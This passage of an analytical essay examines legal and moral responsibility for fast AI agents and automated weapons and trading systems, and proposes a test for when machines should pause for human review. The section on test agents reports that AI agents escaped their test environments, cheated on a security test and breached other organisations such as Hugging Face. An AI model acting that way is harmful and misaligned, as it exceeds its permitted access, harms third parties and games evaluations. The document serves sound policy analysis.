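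AB 316 does not make anyone newly liable. Plaintiffs must still prove every part of their case, and the Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had successfully used the defence. The law therefore mostly confirms what the tribunal told Air Canada. It may matter more as agents become more independent, because it prevents defendants from arguing that an agent's decision broke the chain of causation leading back to them.

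AB 316 does not mention speed. It seems to bar a defendant from arguing that the agent, and not the company, was responsible because the agent acted by itself, too fast for anyone to stop it. But a defendant may still argue that nobody could have foreseen that it would act so fast. A company that knew its agent was fast could not honestly argue this, so the defence mainly protects defendants who did not expect the speed.

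Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, welcome a Stanford paper arguing that autonomy alone should not create a responsibility gap. Srinivasan (2026) is less satisfied with current law. She points out that AB 316 assumes a simple chain in which a developer builds a system, a deployer integrates it and a user directs it, but an agent may do things that nobody in the chain contemplated. She wants legislators to require records that let people trace what happened. Without them, a victim may know that one of three companies was careless but be unable to prove which.

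### When test agents broke into other companies

In the summer of 2026, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and breached other organisations, as Stan (2026) reports in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a security test, according to Farrar.

The developer was also the deployer and the user in these tests, so the defendant is easy to identify. Negligence is the most promising claim. The victim could argue that the developer should have isolated its agents better, and after the first breach a developer would struggle to argue that the next one was unforeseeable. But American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence when the parties have no contract, and the cost of investigating a break-in may count as a purely financial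 loss.

The other doctrines are less useful. Vicarious liability fails because the agent is not a legal person. Strict liability for dangerous activities mainly covers physical harm. The EU's Product Liability Directive does not compensate companies, and it may not cover a model still in testing, because it applies only to products placed on the market or put into service. AB 316 would stop a developer sued in California from blaming the agent, but the victim would still need a valid claim.

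Computer crime laws have a different weakness, because they usually require intent. In March 2026 a US court temporarily barred a shopping agent made by Perplexity from logging in to Amazon accounts. PYMNTS reported that the users had given permission but Amazon had not, and that the case then went to an appeals court. Perplexity had built the agent to log in, but nobody seems to have wanted the test agents to break into anything. Krook discusses the principle of innocent agency, under which somebody who commits a crime through an unwitting person can be guilty of it. Even if courts extended this principle to software, it would still require a human with a guilty mind. He proposes making users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and developers for serious risks to the public.

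If an ordinary customer's agent had broken into another company, more people could be liable. The customer might have given it too much access, the deployer might have left out a safeguard, and the developer might have failed to warn either of them. AB 316 expressly allows each of them to blame the others.

Some commentators think these problems call for new law. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, proposes three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, thinks the remaining gaps are most serious for model developers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House wants to rely on lawsuits rather than new safety rules, but that experts doubt US law covers rogue agents and members of Congress are drafting bills.

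Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) explains that lawsuits could still be useful because companies that expect to pay for harm have a reason to look for risks and build protections before releasing a system. This works only if victims can win. After a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, their main difficulty is proving carelessness and a kind of loss that courts will compensate. A statute that made developers pay for such intrusions regardless of fault would solve both problems, which a ban on blaming the agent does not address.

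### The doctrines compared

| Doctrine | Who pays | Is fault needed? | Is speed a defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicarious liability | The employer | The employee must have done wrong, but the employer need not have | No, but the rule does not cover software |
| Non-delegable duty | The person who had the duty | Somebody must have been careless | No |
| Dangerous animals and activities | The keeper, or whoever carries on the activity | No | No |
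| Spring guns | The person who set the device | Yes, in setting it | No, the law judges an absent owner as if present |
| Contracts made by software (Quoine) | The party that breaks the contract | No | No, the programmer's earlier knowledge matters instead |
| Negligence | Any careless developer, deployer or user | Yes | Only against the complaint that somebody failed to stop the act |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The manufacturer, and sometimes the importer or another supplier | No, but the product must be defective | No |
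| Article 14 of the AI Act | Nobody pays compensation under it, but companies that break it risk fines | A breach of the duty is needed | No, but the Article sets no minimum time |
| California's AB 316 | Whoever is liable under other rules | Depends on the other rule | Not as a way of blaming the AI, but it may be relevant to foreseeability |

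## Who answers for the speed itself

Most legal rules take a machine's speed as given and determine who should pay for the harm. But somebody usually chose that speed, or how much work people would have to check in an hour, and can be responsible for that choice too.

In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) distinguish two reasons why people run short of time. An *inherent time shortage* comes from the situation, as when a missile is already on its way. An *induced time shortage* comes from somebody's choice of pace when the situation would have allowed more time. They are writing about military AI systems that only give advice and leave the decision to a person, who may still have no time to judge.

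### Nuclear early warning

A nuclear missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact. In that time, people have to detect the launch, work out whether it is real and decide how to respond. The nuclear powers broadly agree that humans must decide how to respond, but those humans may not have enough time to do so. Some experts want AI to analyse the sensor data because it might recognise a launch sooner and give leaders longer to think.

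Amoroso and colleagues doubt that leaders would gain any time. Somebody would have to check the AI's warning, since a false one could start a nuclear war, and the check might take more time than the AI had saved. Suppose an AI system detects in one minute what analysts detect in five. If checking its warning takes six minutes, leaders have two minutes less than before.

The check would still be necessary even if the system had an excellent test record. Suppose a real attack happens once in 1,000 years on average, and the system gives a false alarm only once in 100 years. Over 1,000 years it would give ten false alarms and one true one, so any particular alarm would probably be false. Amoroso and colleagues add that AI systems can make mistakes that no human would make, as researchers have shown by searching for inputs that fool them. It is also often hard to find out why a system reached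 its conclusion, which slows the check further.

Even if this argument is right, AI might not always slow decisions down. Officers already have to question warnings from satellites and radar, as Petrov did in 1983, so only the checking that AI adds counts against it. A system that ran alongside the existing analysts might alert them sooner without replacing any of their work. But leaders may not get to use the time it saves. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, warns that faster warning may leave less time to interpret, consult and reassess. A government that responds to earlier warnings by expecting earlier decisions adds an induced shortage of time to the inherent one.

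Even the inherent shortage of time depends partly on earlier choices. Nobody can slow down an incoming missile, but governments decide whether their plans require a response before it lands. A country with submarines that would survive an attack can wait to find out whether one happened, but a country that relies on missiles in known silos has a reason to launch them before they are destroyed. The people who designed its forces this way are partly responsible for the hurry.

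It is unclear how the law would judge a leader who retaliated in good faith against an attack that never happened. According to Amoroso and colleagues, lawyers have discussed such mistakes mostly in connection with cyberattacks, where an error would usually be far less deadly.

### Twenty seconds for each target

Amoroso and colleagues' example of an induced shortage is Israel's selection of bombing targets in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The facts are disputed. On 3 April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army used an AI system called Lavender to mark people as suspected militants. At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people, according to a project page at Utrecht University. In a passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), one source reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before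 authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the target was male, and said the staff were often no more than a "rubber stamp".

The army approved Lavender for wide use after a random sample suggested it was right 90% of the time, according to sources quoted by Ynetnews. One officer spoke of constant pressure to supply more targets. Amoroso and colleagues cite an earlier +972 report, from 2023, in which a source said superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated.

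The Israeli military denies much of this. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF said it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives. It called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It added that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that its procedures require a separate assessment of the military advantage and civilian harm expected from each strike. The version printed in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) opens by calling some of the claims "baseless in fact". The IDF does not say in either version how long analysts spend on a target.

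Both accounts could be partly true, because officers under pressure may skip an examination that the rules require. The figure of 20 seconds comes from one person, and the Guardian's report drew on the same six sources, so it is not independent confirmation. However, The Conversation cites a separate Middle East Eye report, in which an Israeli intelligence source said it was "not feasible at all" for a human to review every AI-generated target. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that the reported haste came from automation bias, pressure to produce targets and fatigue. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, and checking whether a target is male would catch few errors of that kind.

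If the reports are accurate, the shortage of time was mostly artificial. Reviewing each of 37,000 people for 20 seconds takes about 206 hours. Reviewing each for half an hour would take 18,500 hours, which 100 analysts working eight hours a day could finish in just over three weeks. Some targets disappear within minutes, but that does not explain why 20 seconds would be normal.

The officers would then have been supervisors in little more than name, and the people who set the pace would bear more responsibility, since they could have assigned more analysts or accepted fewer targets. But the officers would still bear some blame, because someone who approves a killing after checking only the target's sex knows that they have not checked whether he is a fighter.

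Their incentives made a careful check less likely. Amoroso and colleagues quote Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two writers on AI risk, who observe that officials can blame the machine if they follow it but take the blame themselves if they overrule it and things go wrong. A commander who also rewards high output should expect rubber-stamping.

### Command responsibility

International criminal law already has a rule for superiors who fail to control their subordinates. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), military commanders are guilty of crimes that their forces commit if

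1. they had effective control over those forces,
2. they knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that the forces were committing crimes or about to do so,
3. they failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within their power to prevent or repress the crimes, or to report them for prosecution, and
4. the crimes resulted from their failure to control the forces properly.

Effective control means a real ability to prevent or punish crimes, which rank alone does not provide. The law also expects commanders to do only what is "within their power". In 2018 the ICC's appeal judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, partly because the trial judges had given too little weight to the difficulty of investigating his troops while they fought in another country. A lack of time presumably limits what the law can demand, just as distance does.

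Suppose a commander switches on an autonomous weapon. An hour later, it detects a group of civilians and kills them four seconds later.

| What Article 28 requires | Does the machine's attack fit? |
|---|---|
| A crime by subordinates | No, because a machine cannot commit a crime |
| Effective control | Yes before the attack, when the commander could restrict the weapon or leave it off, but not during the four seconds |
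| Knowledge | The commander could not have known about this attack in time, but may have known that such attacks were likely |
| Failure to prevent | Only if the commander neglected a precaution beforehand |
| Failure to punish or report | There is nobody to punish, unless a person who built or set up the weapon broke the law |

The first requirement is not met even if the machine is slow. The ICC can try only human beings, and war crimes generally require intent, so there is no crime for which the commander could share responsibility. Speed affects the other requirements but does not remove the commander's duty to act beforehand. After a first unlawful attack, the commander should know what the weapon is capable of and stop using it.

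Ordering the weapon's deployment makes a commander criminally liable only in some cases. Commanders who use a machine to kill civilians on purpose are guilty in their own right, just as if they had fired a rifle. So are those who know that the machine will attack civilians in the ordinary course of events, but ICC judges have interpreted this as requiring virtual certainty. A commander who took a foolish risk usually doesn't meet that standard. Article 28 covers commanders who merely should have known, but only when somebody else has committed a crime, so a commander who deploys a machine carelessly can escape liability under both rules.

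Repeated use makes responsibility harder to escape. Amoroso and colleagues argue that Israel, by relying on systems with a reported error rate of about 10%, accepted the "virtual certainty" of attacking people it had no right to attack. If errors are independent and nobody catches them, the probability of at least one error among 100 targets is 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. A court might still hesitate to infer intent in any particular strike, since armies also know that some of their shells will miss. But a commander could no longer claim that the errors were unforeseeable.

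If an officer commits a crime by approving a target after 20 seconds, the commander who set the pace may be responsible under Article 28 of the Rome Statute. If the army replaces the officer with a machine, the commander may escape responsibility because no subordinate has committed a crime. Legislators could prevent this by making it a crime to deploy such a weapon recklessly. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which states would pay for the harm even if no individual was guilty.

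People can still blame the commander morally. The order to deploy is the kind of earlier choice that tracing requires, and a reckless order can deserve severe blame even if no court can punish it.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that can identify incoming missiles and fire at them automatically. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003, one destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to Kuwait, killing Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April, another destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White.

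A British military inquiry found that the Patriot had classified the Tornado as a missile heading for its radar. The aircraft did not reply to the electronic signal that identifies friendly planes, probably because its equipment had failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Their training covered how to recognise general types of threat, but not how to spot false alarms.

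If the threat was real, the crew had little time to act, and waiting for the missile to change course could have killed them. But other people had decided how the crew would handle such moments. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance and found that the army operated it largely automatically and trained crews to trust the software. That suited a heavy missile attack, but in this war the Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board noted that the batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even very rare errors could be fatal.

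Much of the responsibility for the one-minute decision that killed the Tornado's crew lies with people who had years to prevent it. The board noted that the electronic identification system had also performed poorly in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had seriously tried to fix it. Article 28 does not apply here, because the Patriot crews made a mistake and committed no war crime. The families could still demand an explanation from whoever chose the automatic procedures and left a known fault in place.

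### The excuse from competition

People who set a dangerous pace often cite their rivals as the reason. Sparrow predicted this competitive pressure in air combat in 2007, and Amoroso and colleagues write that the fear of falling behind already influences the strategy of leading military powers. In a related argument about developing AI, War Room (2025), a journal of the US Army War College, warns that other countries may have less constrained ideas about what the technology can become.

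This excuse is most convincing when somebody is already under attack. Suppose a missile flying at 700 metres a second appears 20 kilometres from a ship. It will arrive in 29 seconds. If the officers need 40 seconds to identify it and fire, a gun that waits for their approval will fire too late, but an automatic gun may save everyone on board. The automatic gun is justified because a slower defence would fail and because it prevents more harm than its mistakes are likely to cause. It would not be justified in a crowded air corridor, however fast the enemy's missiles were.

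An enemy's speed is a much weaker reason for approving bombing targets in 20 seconds than for automating the defence of a ship or a city. Choosing targets more slowly may sacrifice some military advantage, but it does not usually leave a ship or a city undefended. The civilians who would die from a mistake are also not responsible for the enemy's speed.

The excuse is weaker still in business. A company that slows down its coding agent may lose customers to a faster competitor, but that doesn't give it the right to put other people's data at greater risk. It also can't safely rely on the defence that competitors omit the same precaution, which failed for the tug owner in The T.J. Hooper.

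Competition may simply mean that more people are to blame. In Bierczynski v. Rogers (1968), two drivers were racing on a public road in Delaware when one of them crashed into an oncoming car. The state's Supreme Court held both liable, including the driver whose car had hit nobody. If two trading firms remove safety checks to keep up with each other, an investor harmed as a result has a similar complaint against both.

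Whether anyone has to join a race depends partly on what the competitors want. Suppose two armies can each keep human approval or drop it. If each army's best outcome is to drop it alone and its worst is to keep it alone, each has a reason to drop it whatever the other does. Both may then end up worse off than if both had kept it, a situation game theorists call a *prisoner's dilemma*. But if each army's best outcome is for both to keep approval, and each would drop it only out of fear of the other, the race is avoidable, and reliable information about what the other army is doing might be enough to prevent it.

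The first army to stop requiring human approval usually bears more responsibility than one that follows, because it had more freedom to choose and could foresee that its rival would respond. An army that starts a race for speed should not be able to use the lack of time as an excuse, just as a defendant should not be able to rely on an emergency he carelessly created. However, it is often hard to tell who started, because each side reacts to what it suspects the other is building. Armies that follow have also had longer to learn what can go wrong.

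It may matter more who can stop the race for speed now. A small company or army that slows down alone may only lose, while the largest ones can negotiate rules for everybody, so they have a stronger obligation to try. Common rules reduce the disadvantage of waiting, as when a stock exchange halts trading for all firms at once.

### The US directive and the UN talks

The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before forces use them. It exempts certain weapons that protect bases and vehicles from attacks that leave little time to respond or come in overwhelming numbers. A human operator must supervise these weapons, and they may not select people as targets.

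The ship's gun fits this exemption well. But the directive defines supervision as the ability to step in before damage becomes unacceptable, and with an attack this fast, an operator might be able to prevent only the second mistaken shot. A Patriot battery in automatic mode could arguably qualify too, and aircraft count as objects even with people inside. The exemption exists because waiting is dangerous, but that danger does not show that the weapons are safe.

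Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to write elements of a possible agreement by consensus, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). More than 70 states came to regard the group's draft as a good enough basis for negotiations. On 5 September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

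The conference that had to decide what to do next ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted such negotiations but the US and others opposed a specific mandate. Reuters also lists Russia and Israel among the opponents. The countries agreed instead to continue discussions for two more years, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report on KSL.

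The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome a significant step forward and a mandate to begin drafting an instrument. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. These descriptions are compatible, because countries can draft rules without promising to make them binding.

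A government that blocks binding rules weakens its excuse that competition forces it to build fast weapons, since it helps keep its rivals' weapons fast. It could reply that a treaty would restrain only honest countries, because a software update could remove a human approval step the day after an inspector saw it working. This is a serious problem, but it is a better reason to work on inspections than to refuse to negotiate.

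A treaty on autonomous weapons might also not cover the kind of approvals reported in Gaza, where a person authorised each strike. Amoroso and colleagues therefore also want binding rules for AI systems that advise on military decisions. They suggest putting the requirements into national military manuals if countries cannot agree on binding rules, since an army can do this without waiting for its rivals.

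## When a machine ought to wait for a person

Whoever sets a machine's pace can also make it wait for a person before certain actions, but choosing those actions is difficult. A coding agent that asked permission before every command would save nobody any work, but if it never asked, it could wipe a live database. The threshold for pausing has to lie between these extremes, and a simple calculation helps to find it.

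### An illustrative test

Suppose a company is deciding whether its system should hold a certain type of action for review. As a rough illustration, a pause is worth having when

*p* × *c* × *H* > *D* + *B*

where

- *p* is the chance that the action is wrong,
- *c* is the chance that a reviewer catches a wrong action,
- *H* is the harm avoided by catching it,
- *D* is the cost of the delay, and
- *B* is the average cost of good actions that the reviewer wrongly blocks.

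The test resembles Learned Hand's formula for negligence, but it allows for reviewers who miss mistakes or see them where there are none.

This example uses invented numbers to show when a coding agent should wait for approval before deleting a live database. One deletion request in 50 is a mistake, a reviewing engineer catches four mistakes out of five, and losing the database would cost $200,000. The review therefore saves an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × $200,000 = $3,200 per request. Holding the job for an hour costs $40. The engineer also refuses one good request in 20, at a cost of $100 each time, which adds about $5 per request. The agent should clearly wait, since the review saves $3,200 and costs about $45.

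If the agent is about to delete a test copy that anyone could rebuild for $200, the pause saves only $3.20 and costs $45. With these numbers, a pause is worthwhile only if a mistaken deletion would cost more than about $2,800.

Emergency braking gives the opposite result. Suppose a car's software is about to brake hard, and one in ten of its alarms is false. Braking for a false alarm costs $2,000 on average because the car behind may run into it. If the car waits a second for the driver to object, a surprised driver might catch one false alarm in 20, which saves an average of 0.1 × 0.05 × $2,000 = $10 per alarm. But if the delay makes the average crash $50,000 worse in the nine cases out of ten where the hazard is real, it costs an average of $45,000 per alarm. Even a driver who caught every false alarm would save only $200. Uber accepted a similar trade-off when it suppressed braking for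 a second in Tempe.

The main difference is how much harm a delay can do. The database is safe while the engineer reads the request, but the car keeps moving towards the obstacle.

### How long and how often

A pause does nothing unless it lasts long enough for somebody to review the action. If the agent waits five seconds and then goes ahead, the engineer may not even have seen the request. A longer wait gives the engineer a better chance of catching a mistake, but it also costs more. Continuing the database example:

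| Time held | Chance of catching a mistake | Average saving | Average cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 10 minutes | 40% | $1,600 | $12 | $1,588 |
| 1 hour | 80% | $3,200 | $45 | $3,155 |
| 2 days | 90% | $3,600 | $1,925 | $1,675 |

Two days is too long here because the job costs $40 for every hour it waits. Waiting costs little when nobody needs the held action to finish. Railway's 48-hour delay presumably avoids most of the cost this way, since customers can carry on working while the deleted volume waits for permanent removal.

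Reviewers' attention fades, so adding pauses can make each review less reliable. Suppose the agent asks for 200 approvals a day, five for live databases and 195 for test copies. The engineer starts approving requests without reading them, and the chance of catching a mistake falls from 80% to 20%. The 195 pauses for test copies now save 195 × 0.02 × 0.2 × $200 = $156 a day, but the drop in the catch rate costs 5 × 0.02 × 0.6 × $200,000 = $12,000 a day on the live databases.

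The test leaves out this burden because it covers only one action at a time. Companies therefore have to limit how often their machines pause, and a company with one reviewer should set a higher threshold for pausing than a company with ten.

Rationing does not prevent automation complacency, though. A reviewer who has seen only good requests for months will probably expect the next one to be good too.

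### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Stock markets are the best place to look for evidence about pauses. American exchanges have had rules for halting trading since 1988, and the most famous halt lasted five seconds.

At 2:32 pm on 6 May 2010, when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so it sold faster as other people's panicked trading raised the volume.

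*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official report on what followed. The E-mini fell 5.1% in about 13 minutes, and buyers almost disappeared. By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. At that point the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. The fund's program kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

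The five-second halt was too short for anyone to reconsider an investment. If it caused the recovery, it probably did so by giving buyers' orders time to arrive and by interrupting programs that were reacting to one another. Prices may also have fallen far enough to attract buyers anyway. Because the halt did not give a person time to judge an action, as a deliberate pause is meant to, the recovery is little evidence of whether human judgement would have helped.

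The halt covered only the E-mini. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. A market-wide halt required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, but the Dow fell 9.2%, as IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers Part 1* (2020) explains. Most people thought afterwards that it would have been better if the market-wide halt had triggered.

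Kirilenko and colleagues find that high-frequency traders, whose programs trade within fractions of a second, did not cause the crash but made it worse. These traders often took the last contracts available at a good price before slower traders could reach them. The paper recommends short halts followed by an auction to reopen trading, rather than taxes or fees, because fast traders would pass those costs on to everybody else.

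### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a brokerage that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, had much longer than five seconds to stop its mistake. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, describes the mistake in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

In late July 2012, a technician copied new software to only seven of the eight computers that sent Knight's orders to the market. On 1 August, a setting meant for the new software switched on an old program on the eighth computer. Knight had stopped using this program in 2003. It originally stopped trading once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted the shares, and nobody had tested the program since. Now it kept sending orders after a customer's order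 was filled. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

Knight's staff had several chances to notice the problem. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen did not display the limit or sound an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Exceeding the limit also did not stop the orders.

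The technicians then looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven computers that were working correctly, which started the old program on those too.

The loss was about $10 million a minute. Disconnecting the system would have delayed customers' orders, but that would surely have cost far less, so the pause test is easy to apply here. Knight had not worked this out beforehand. The SEC found that the technicians needed clear guidance about when to disconnect a faulty system. An automatic stop at the account's limit would have been even better, because it would not have depended on anyone making a good decision during a crisis.

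Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first under a 2010 rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to markets. Firms must have these controls in place before they trade, so a firm can break the rule even if its staff do everything they can once trouble starts.

### What market-wide halts do

Exchanges can also halt trading in all shares at once, using circuit breakers. In the United States, the S&P 500 must fall by a set percentage from the previous day's close to trigger one, according to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) gives the corresponding rules for South Korea.

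| Stage | United States | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| First | 7% fall, 15 minutes | 8% fall, 20 minutes |
| Second | 13% fall, 15 minutes | 15% fall, 20 minutes |
| Third | 20% fall, rest of the day | 20% fall, rest of the day |

After each of the two shorter halts, Korea holds a ten-minute auction at a single price. The US thresholds were falls of 10%, 20% and 30% in the Dow until the SEC replaced them in 2013. American exchanges also pause trading in a single share if its price reaches the edge of a permitted band and stays there for 15 seconds, according to the official guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*. The band moves with the share's average price over the previous five minutes.

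On 6 November 2026, South Korea halted trading on its main stock market for the tenth time that year (The Korea Times, *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off*, 2026). It also has a milder measure called a *sidecar*, which stops program trading for five minutes. A selling sidecar starts when index futures have been down at least 5% for a minute (The Korea Times, *KRX activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall*, 2026). By 30 July, the exchange had used sidecars on the main market 43 times that year, compared with 26 during the 2008 financial crisis. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* that shares often kept falling until a full halt began. In September, Im (2026) described growing doubts about whether sidecars still worked in *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*

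These figures do not show that sidecars fail, since shares might have fallen faster without them. But an emergency measure that takes effect more than once a week on average is a weak sign that something exceptional is happening.

A halt may even cause some of the selling it is supposed to stop. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) calls this the *magnet effect*. Investors who expect a halt know they will be unable to sell during it, so some sell early, which pushes the price closer to the threshold and gives others a reason to sell. In E-mini trading data from 2013 to 2020, prices became more volatile and trading increased as the market approached a halt. That pattern alone would not prove that the prospect of a halt was the cause, because a market that has already fallen a long way is usually volatile. But it fits the predictions of the paper's mathematical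 model, which compares the same market with and without a circuit breaker.

In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted stock trading when the market fell 5%. The halt took effect on two of the rule's first four days, and China soon abolished the rule.

Other studies of the four American halts of March 2020 reached more favourable conclusions. *Circuit Breakers and Market Quality*, published by the exchanges' own trade association, found that selling pressure eased and trading became cheaper after the halts, and that traders held back just before a halt, the opposite of the magnet effect. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices were more volatile immediately after reopening, but that investors bought more of the shares that had fallen furthest. Four halts within ten days of the same crisis are a small sample. Hui Chen, one of the researchers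 who studied the magnet effect, told Vereckey there were "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" before the halts, so trading might have recovered without them.

Halts therefore seem to help at least sometimes, but the threshold matters a great deal. Chen advises regulators to set it well outside a market's normal movements, and to look for both a fall in prices and direct evidence that trading has broken down.

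Both pieces of advice apply to AI agents. At Knight, a check that compared the orders leaving the system with the orders entering it would have revealed the fault almost immediately, regardless of price movements. People also adapt to a pause they expect. If an agent has to wait for approval before paying more than $10,000, staff in a hurry may ask it to make two payments of $6,000. A limit on total daily payments would be harder to get around.

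### Actions that nobody can undo

The pause test adds up expected gains and losses, and many people think this leaves out things that matter, such as irreversibility. An irreversible action removes the chance to decide differently after learning more. Economists call the value of that chance *option value*.

Suppose a company can save $1,000 in storage by deleting old records. There is a one-in-ten chance that a court will ask for them next month, and without them the company would lose $8,000. Deleting them now is worth $1,000 − $800 = $200 on average, so it is better than keeping them forever. But if the company waits a month, it will know whether the court wants them. Deleting them then would save only $900, and the company could do it nine times out of ten, so waiting is worth $810 on average, $610 more than deleting the records now.

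Consequentialists, who judge actions only by their results, can reply that option value is a result, so anyone who uses the test properly will include it. They are right, as the example shows by putting a number on the value of waiting. But the company can do the calculation only because it knows what it might learn and when. With new kinds of machine, people often don't know this, and a wrong estimate does more damage if nobody can reverse the action. This is a good practical reason to set a lower pause threshold for irreversible actions.

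A machine ought to wait for a person when the harm from acting would be both serious and permanent, and when someone would learn something useful by waiting. Irreversibility alone is not enough reason to pause. Most emails can't be unsent, yet hardly anyone wants to approve each email an agent sends. Waiting can also do irreversible harm, as when a donated organ spoils while a committee deliberates.

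### Risks to other people

The test also doesn't account for who gains and who loses. Suppose a company's delivery robots could wait for a remote operator before crossing a crowded pavement. Each wait would cost the company $1 and prevent an average of 80 cents' worth of injuries to pedestrians. Under the test, the robots should not wait. But the company would then save money by leaving pedestrians to bear injuries from a risk they never agreed to.

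How bad this is depends partly on whether the people affected had accepted the risk. Knight's shareholders lost heavily, but they had chosen to invest in a trading firm, whereas other investors had not chosen to rely on its software. Knight accounted for more than half of all trading in 37 stocks while their prices moved by over 10%, and as a result some investors got worse prices and others got better ones.

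A consequentialist can answer that the company could pay for the injuries and still be 20 cents better off each time. Pedestrians might also benefit from cheap deliveries. If a risk were acceptable only when everyone exposed to it had agreed, nobody could drive.

The last point shows that acceptance cannot be an absolute requirement. The point about compensation is weaker, because compensation helps only if the company pays it, and no payment can make up for a death. A fair threshold would therefore be lower when the possible harm is physical and the people at risk have neither accepted it nor gained much from it. A company that wants a higher threshold could ask those people, or at least their elected council, before it sends out the robots.

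### The claim to a human judge

Some people believe that certain decisions should wait for a person even if a machine would decide better. Examples include sending someone to prison, taking a child away from its parents and choosing whom to kill. These people think anyone subject to such a decision is entitled to be heard by another person, who can show mercy and answer for the outcome.

This claim is hard to express as a harm that a reviewer might prevent, because the person has grounds for complaint even when the machine's decision is right. It also does not apply to every decision. In *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017), the philosopher Patrick Lin said that the control people need depends on the kind of decision. The psychologist Joshua Greene suggested that people should at least choose which decisions to hand over. For example, someone should have decided to let a walking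 robot place its own feet, but nobody needs to approve each step.

The EU already recognises a limited claim of this sort. Article 22 of the GDPR, its data protection law, restricts decisions that machines make alone when those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects on people. Nannini and colleagues list Article 22 among the rules for AI agents used in recruitment.

Consequentialists object that human judges also make mistakes. If a machine reached the wrong verdict in 2% of trials and human judges did so in 5%, insisting on human judges would mean 30 more wrong verdicts in every 1,000 trials. Having had a human judge might not console an innocent person in prison. Consequentialists can also count the comfort people take in a hearing as a benefit, and weigh it against those 30 mistakes.

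A court could respect both concerns by letting the machine give its verdict first and letting the defendant choose whether a human should reconsider it before it takes effect. Defendants who trust the machine could keep the lower error rate, and the others would get their hearing. This would not work for someone an autonomous weapon has selected as a target, because that person cannot appeal. Anyone who thinks that even a target is owed a human decision has to oppose all such weapons, including those that make fewer mistakes than soldiers.

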